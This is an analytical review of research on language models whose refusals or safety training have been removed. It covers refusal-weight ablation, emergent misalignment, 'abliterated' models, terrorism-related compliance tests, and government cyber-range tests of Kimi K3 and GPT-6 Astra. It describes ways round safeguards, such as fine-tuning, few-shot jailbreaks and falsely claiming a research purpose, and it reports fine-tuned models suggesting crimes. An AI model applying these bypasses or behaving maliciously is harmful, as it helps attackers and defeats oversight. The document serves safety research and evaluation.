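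### Where the separation may come from

Orgad and colleagues think that safety training creates this separation. They could cut harmful answers by at most 47.5% in the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 92.2% in the chat version while losing no more than 5 points of trivia accuracy. For Qwen models, the cuts were about as large in the base versions as in the chat versions, but the base versions already refused many requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusals.

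The next table shows a stricter comparison, in which the researchers removed refusals and also wrote the start of the harmful answer. It gives the largest cut in harmfulness they achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 points.

| Model | Reduction in harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, without explicit safety training | 39.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 38.5% |
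| Olmo 3 7B after preference optimization | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 96.6% |

These reductions are larger than the one for Llama above because the requests came from the same collection that the researchers used to find the weights. The comparison between training stages still suggests that learning to refuse is not enough to produce the deeper separation. Olmo had already learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, but the separation appeared only with preference optimization.

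This is good evidence that post-training changes how harmful answers are organized inside the model. It is weaker evidence that safety training specifically causes the change, because preference optimization also teaches other behavior, and any long further training might have a similar effect. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment is needed. Researchers could train the same model twice, with and without the safety examples in the preference data, and see whether the separation appears in both.

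### Why "general ability minus refusal" is incomplete

These results suggest that removing a chat model's refusals may not be enough for it to apply its ordinary abilities fully to harmful tasks. If the model writes harmful answers partly with weights specific to those answers, its success also depends on whether those weights still work. Two models with equal programming skill could then give different amounts of help with malware even if neither refused.

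However, the special weights don't seem to contain most of the relevant knowledge. After the removal, Llama could still explain why requests were harmful, though the average quality of its explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. The researchers had to begin the answers themselves, because the model otherwise refused to discuss the requests.

Training the altered models on 30 harmful examples then brought back much of their ability to give harmful answers. As in the unlearning experiments, most of the knowledge must still have been in the models.

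Orgad and colleagues call the recovery large in their main discussion and partial in their detailed results, and "partial" seems more accurate. A language model rated the altered models' answers as less useful to an attacker than those of ordinary models given the same training. When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, one altered model named the tool and described its purpose but left out the technical design that the ordinary model supplied. StrongREJECT gave the two answers fairly similar scores, 0.81 and 0.95.

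The weights also cannot produce harmful answers on their own. When the researchers set all the other weights to zero, the model stopped working. Writing malware still requires the parts of the network that handle language and programming in general. Orgad and colleagues describe the weights as necessary, but with fine-tuning a model can evidently relearn what they did or produce harmful answers without them.

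Refusal also seems to be controlled at one point in the network, while the production of harmful answers is spread across the layers. The researchers reproduced the full effect of removing refusal weights by changing only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the model. For the harmful answers, they had to change half of Llama's layers, and in the Qwen models no stretch of half the layers was enough.

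The special weights plausibly connect ordinary skills to requests the model has learned to treat as forbidden. Removing them raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2.3% to 70.1%, which supports this reading. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so the weights may be tied to the subjects of refused requests rather than to harm itself.

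If so, the complication matters less for attack tasks that look like ordinary work. An agent asked to find a flaw in code may use the same weights whether its user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. Orgad and colleagues studied written answers to openly harmful requests, so their results don't show whether agents depend on these special weights too.

Removing the weights would not be a reliable defense for an open-weight model. An attacker can retrain the model, and some jailbreaks still worked without retraining. When the prompt contained 16 invented examples of compliance, the altered Llama scored 0.245 for harmfulness, slightly more than the ordinary model's 0.218.

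### Willingness and bad intent

A model without refusals will help a user who asks for something harmful, but it won't necessarily behave maliciously toward a user who asks for ordinary advice. That malicious behavior is called emergent misalignment, and it occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly.

Betley and coauthors discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether the effect depends on safety training.

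A helpful-only version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training scored 7% for misalignment on 44 questions meant to reveal malicious or unethical behavior, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas, including replies to vulnerable users.

The researchers then trained it on incorrect answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. The ordinary GPT-4o did too, to a similar degree. After training on bad car advice, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect. The wrong answers therefore caused the misbehavior, and a lack of safety training was neither enough to cause it nor necessary.

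Safety training may still offer some protection in other circumstances. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, the helpful-only versions became more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

Emergent misalignment also looks different inside the model. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, and found that a feature they call the "toxic persona" was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, while removing a separate set of weights reduced it much more.

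The two can still occur together, as the earlier finding of emergent misalignment in some helpful-only models shows. Harmful examples used to remove refusals might also teach a model to be malicious or careless with the truth, which would make it less useful to an attacker, who needs correct instructions. A study that removes refusals through training should therefore also ask the model ordinary questions, since a model that gives its users bad advice may fail at an attack even if it has the skill and doesn't refuse.

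## Released models with their safeguards off

Anyone can download a model that someone else has already modified to remove its refusals. Researchers and governments have also tested released models, and company models with some protections switched off, on tasks closer to real attacks than most of the experiments above. None of this evidence includes the full set of matched model versions needed to separate transfer from the effects of other training, tools or the user's own skill. It is more useful for showing which models people can get and what current models can do without safeguards.

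### How common modified models are

In October 2024, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed 771 models labeled "abliterated". By March 2026, people had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first counts only models with one label and the second is a rough total for a different group.

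Neither figure is a good measure of how much these models are used. One edited model can appear on the site many times because people upload compressed copies and variants, and models edited privately aren't counted. The label is also only the uploader's description. The edited Llama 3.1 that David and Gervais tested couldn't use its tools properly, so at least some published versions would make poor assistants for an attack.

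The number of ordinary downloads may matter more. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. Many of those are probably repeat downloads by the same people or programs, but each copy could be edited to remove its safeguards for a few dollars.

Very large models are harder to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a home computer. Size doesn't prevent people from removing a model's refusals, though, and researchers have removed them from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A company in a permissive country could run an edited model on its own servers and sell access, so customers wouldn't need the hardware to run it themselves.

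### Requests about terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot test of 23 open-weight and four closed models in July 2026. Two of the 27 were community-made versions with their safety training removed. The organization included them as a worst case and tested them against their standard counterparts.

The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. Each prompt gave an openly harmful purpose, a research purpose, or no particular purpose. They gave each model each prompt once, with no jailbreak or follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 responses in total.

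The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If the responses were spread evenly across the models, each one responded to about 92 prompts, so the margin of error on the 89% is about 6 points either way. The models clearly complied with many kinds of terrorism-related request, but some of these may not have been new to them, since the builders may have used similar requests when they removed the refusals.

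Many standard models were also willing to help. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases might have counted both groups as refusals, for a rate of 72%.

Changing the stated purpose of a request from harm to research, while keeping its technical content the same, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. An attacker can therefore get some of the benefit of removing a model's safety training by lying about the purpose. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security, planning with agents and autonomous operations, where removing safety training would make the least difference.

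The testers tried to measure competence by having an agent run equivalent web searches, then judging whether the model's response went beyond what a competent person could find that way. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one response about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what such a person could find. Only two of the 27 models were modified, so at least 13 of the 25 standard models also gave such a response.

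One such response in about 92 is a low threshold, and a count of models doesn't show whether the modified ones gave better answers than their counterparts. Comparing the accuracy of each pair's answers would help settle that.

### Kimi K3's safeguards

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on hacking. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

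The institutes tested the hosted model with those safeguards still in place and published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The safeguards either failed to stop the model or were never meant to cover this kind of work. In either case, removing the model's refusals could hardly have raised its scores, because it was already attempting the tasks.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. It covers 41 flaws and gives credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

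The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

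K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even one success is informative, because it came from an open-weight developer's model about three months after UK AISI reported the first completion of this network by any model, in April. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

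The comparison with the American models is good evidence of relative skill, but it can mislead readers about what the public can access. The institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do, and the public can't use them that way. K3 reached step 17 with its own safeguards in place.

AISI planned to test K3 again once the weights were public. If an edited version scored higher, that result would still need to be compared with performance on ordinary coding tasks, as with the other agent studies. A comparison with K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, would be even harder to interpret because further training increased that model's hacking ability even without the security data.

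### The Zero Energy network

By December 2026, the strongest closed models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated network, which belongs to a fictional research company. Unlike The Last Ones, this network has strong security controls and no planted way in.

The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They had no internet access and no human help. The table combines results from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

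| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. With twelve successes out of twelve, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but the difference from the older model is far too large to be chance. In 2025, gpt-oss scored 0% on OpenAI's own simulated networks unless it got hints.

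AISI observed the Astra models going beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. This required knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, all of which have ordinary uses. The result fits the view that a difficult attack mostly requires general skill in programming and research. It doesn't prove that view, because OpenAI may also have trained the models on security work, and the test didn't compare them with a version that lacked such training.

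### What "safeguards off" meant

AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the models were tested "with cyber safeguards disabled". The phrase doesn't necessarily mean that anyone retrained the models or edited their weights.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two kinds of safeguard, monitoring systems around the model and training that makes the model refuse. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching off the monitoring would leave the trained refusals in place, while a helpful-only version would have neither safeguard.

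According to OpenAI, the safeguards switched off in an earlier exercise with AISI were the cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking requests. The December test may have used the same arrangement, in which case the models still had their safety training and attacked the network anyway, perhaps because a request to attack a test network looks like legitimate security work. The models may instead have been helpful-only versions, which would not have refused. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so any remaining refusals had no visible effect on the outcome.

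The institute also disabled the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model never succeeded. Removing the safeguards was therefore not enough, and the newer models succeeded because they were more competent. Nobody has published a matched run with the safeguards on, so the test can't show how many of the successes they would have prevented.

### Missing defenders and extra access

An error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI plans to test the next version from starting points both outside and inside the network.

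The network ran automatic protection software on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for the intrusion or responded to it. An attack lasting 15 or 42 hours would have given such a team time to notice it and cut off the machines involved. One standard Windows protection was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

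Some of these features could have made the attack harder. Real users make mistakes and real companies forget to update old systems, so intruders often have easier ways in than the test network offered. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also cautioned that the test doesn't prove they can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team.

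Astra's weights aren't public, but Haigh expects an equally skilled open-weight model in 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight releases trail the best models by four to six months. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of six to twelve months. Kimi K3 trailed by less than that in first completing The Last Ones but by more in reliability, so the lag depends on the measure.

### A trial with novices

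In the hacking tests, the model carries out the attack itself, but in laboratory work a person has to follow the model's advice. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

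The implications of this result for safety removal depend partly on whether the models could refuse. If they declined some of the novices' questions, a version without refusals might have helped more. If they answered everything, removing refusals would have changed nothing, and the obstacle was the quality of the advice or the novices' ability to use it. A null result for the whole group is compatible with either explanation. Conversation logs could help distinguish them by showing how often a model declined a question that a participant needed answered.

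A model can give the right procedure and still be of little help to a beginner. Written instructions rarely convey how a step should look or feel when it goes well. A novice whose experiment fails may not notice the detail that explains the failure, and so can't report it to the model. The novice also has to recognize when the model is wrong. Exams don't test any of this, because they give the model a complete question and score its answer at once.

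Small chances of failure also add up over a long procedure. In an invented example, a task has five steps, and a novice with correct instructions gets each one right 60% of the time. The novice's chance of completing the task is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If the advice is right for only 90% of the steps, the chance of success falls to 54% for each step and 4.6% for the whole task. The better advice therefore raises the success rate by 3.2 percentage points.

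A trial of 153 people, split into two equal groups, would almost certainly miss that difference. At success rates this low, its margin of error is about 7 or 8 points, and detecting a 3.2-point gain reliably would take roughly 900 people in each group. That gain would still mean about 70% more successes, which could matter a great deal if many people tried. The finding of "no significant benefit" is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect on novices than against a modest one.

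The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who might complete each step 95% of the time and lack only a particular piece of knowledge. Their chance of finishing would be 77% with one of the same two sources of advice and 46% with the other, a difference of 31 points. A model with its refusals removed could be very useful to a specialist from a neighboring field even if it were nearly useless to a beginner. Later models may also help novices more than those of mid-2025 did, through better questions or analysis of photographs of failed work.

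### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence that people use modified open-weight models to cause harm concerns image generators rather than language models. Casper and colleagues cite investigations by the Internet Watch Foundation and others that found modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People fine-tuned and shared these models specifically for that use, so the cases are mainly evidence about task-specific training.

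Casper and colleagues also cite a 2025 investigation in which Simonovich identified variants of open-weight models fine-tuned to perform malicious tasks. These variants suggest that some attackers see a benefit in training a model on such tasks as well as removing its refusals, although a seller might also advertise special training that adds very little.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals don't show how many of the tools, if any, had modified weights, or whether the attackers would have managed without them. A case would be evidence of transfer only if investigators recovered the model, established how someone had removed its refusals, and found in the conversation records a step that the attacker could not have completed alone.
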